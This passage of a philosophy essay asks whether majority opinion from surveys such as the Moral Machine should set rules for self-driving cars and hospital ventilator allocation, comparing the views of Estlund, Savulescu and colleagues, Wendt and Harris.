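The table applies the whole sequence of tests to a car that must hit either a younger or an older person.

| Step | Result for a rule that favours the young |
|---|---|
| Identify the ground | Supporters could appeal to either |
| Size of the majority | About three-quarters of the Moral Machine's decisions spared the younger group |
| Competence | No independent check exists, and ethical theories disagree |
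| Independence | Visitors may share assumptions about the value of old people's lives |
| Past majorities | The old would bear the cost, and most respondents were young, educated men |
| Wording and format | In another study, about 80% chose equal treatment when they could |
| Fair say | Visitors chose themselves and had no reason to think their answers would bind anyone |
| Acceptance | No evidence that people would refuse a car that ignored age |
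| Consent | Older pedestrians gave none |
| Developers' claims | The Moral Machine team want the results to inform policy, not dictate it |
| Weight | Evidence for a regulator at most; no role where the law forbids the rule, as in Germany |

Savulescu and colleagues trust the survey more than this. They accept that the sample was unrepresentative, but are reassured that no demographic group had the opposite preference. They also note that respondents gave similar answers whether they saw pictures or read descriptions. This is some evidence against a framing effect, but both versions could have misled people in the same way by leaving out equal treatment.

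They then consider three moral theories. A utilitarian would usually favour the young, who have more future well-being to lose. A contractualist plausibly would too, since someone who didn't know which person she would be has more to lose if she turns out to be the younger one. The Kantian approach, which they associate with the German commission, rules out choosing by age.

The "Intensive Care Lifeboat" study complicates the contractualist answer. Participants chose which of two infants to save when there were not enough resources for both. They favoured the infant who would live longer when the difference was large, but tended to prefer a coin toss when one would live to 40 and the other to 41. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that a car might similarly save a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old but choose at random between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old.

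Their paper leaves the question of age to further deliberation and research, calling age "potentially relevant" and saying that perhaps only large differences should count. But it rejects sex as a criterion because all three theories do, and it gives the preference for saving more lives a strong claim to shape policy because two theories support it.

A programmer would still need to know what counts as a large difference. If the threshold were 40 years, the car would save a 10-year-old rather than a 55-year-old, but choose at random between a 20-year-old and a 55-year-old. No survey result in the paper supports a threshold of 40 years over 30 or 50.

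A regulator also could not use the poll as a tie-breaker, because a tie-breaker chooses between options that everyone involved already regards as permissible, and a Kantian denies that favouring the young is permissible. The regulator would first have to reject the Kantian's objection, and the poll gives her no argument for doing so.

### When the grounds conflict

Suppose an elected council asks an assembly of randomly chosen residents to hear evidence and choose the ventilator rule, and promises to adopt it. The assembly chooses order of arrival. The procedure was fair, but the hospital's manager has good reason to think the majority made a moral mistake, because ranking patients by their chance of recovery would save many more lives without treating anyone unfairly.

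Suppose the hospital instead copies a ranking by recovery from a survey in other cities. The respondents passed every check on competence and independence, so their majority is probably right. But none of the patients the ranking governs had a say in it.

The table applies each position to these cases, which the philosophers themselves did not discuss.

| Position | Probably wrong, but fair | Probably right, but nobody had a say |
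|---|---|---|
| Epistemic ground alone | Drop the rule | Keep it |
| Fair say alone | Follow the rule if it respects everyone's equal standing | Let residents or their representatives decide |
| Estlund | Follow it if the procedure qualifies and the rule isn't too unjust | Treat the survey as evidence, without authority |
| Savulescu and colleagues | Reject it if most reasonable theories do; otherwise weigh it | Recommend it if it fits the theories, then submit it to the democratic process |
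| Wendt | Weigh its acceptability against its injustice | Favour it if it is just, and count any lack of acceptability against it |
| Harris | Let moral argument decide | Keep it only if moral argument supports it |

In the first case, Estlund's manager is in the jailer's position. She may think the assembly was wrong, say so publicly and ask the council to reopen the matter, but she should use the assembly's rule in the meantime. Estlund accepts that some laws are too unjust to bind anyone, but he gives no formula for identifying them. His limits would probably allow a somewhat less efficient ranking but not the exclusion of disabled patients.

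The reason the assembly went wrong also matters. If its members understood the evidence and gave more weight to waiting than the manager would, her only ground for objecting is her own judgement. If someone gave them false survival figures, the procedure failed, much as a trial fails when the prosecution forges evidence. Even a defender of fair say can then accept her reason for demanding a new decision.

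The second case is easier if the hospital can treat the rule as temporary. Suppose ranking by recovery would save two more lives a month than any alternative, and a fair procedure for residents to choose a rule would take six months. If the manager waited for their decision before ranking by recovery, 12 more patients would die. Patients will arrive in the meantime, so she has to use some rule that residents haven't chosen, and she may as well use the one that is probably right. But she should ask the council to start the procedure now, and she shouldn't present the survey from other cities as her own residents' decision.

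If the residents then choose order of arrival, someone who relies only on the epistemic ground will tell her to keep the better rule. Estlund would tell her to give it up, provided the new procedure meets his conditions and the result isn't too unjust. She would then be replacing a rule she has good reason to think saves more lives, and would owe the patients made worse off by the change an explanation of why the residents' decision should count for that much.
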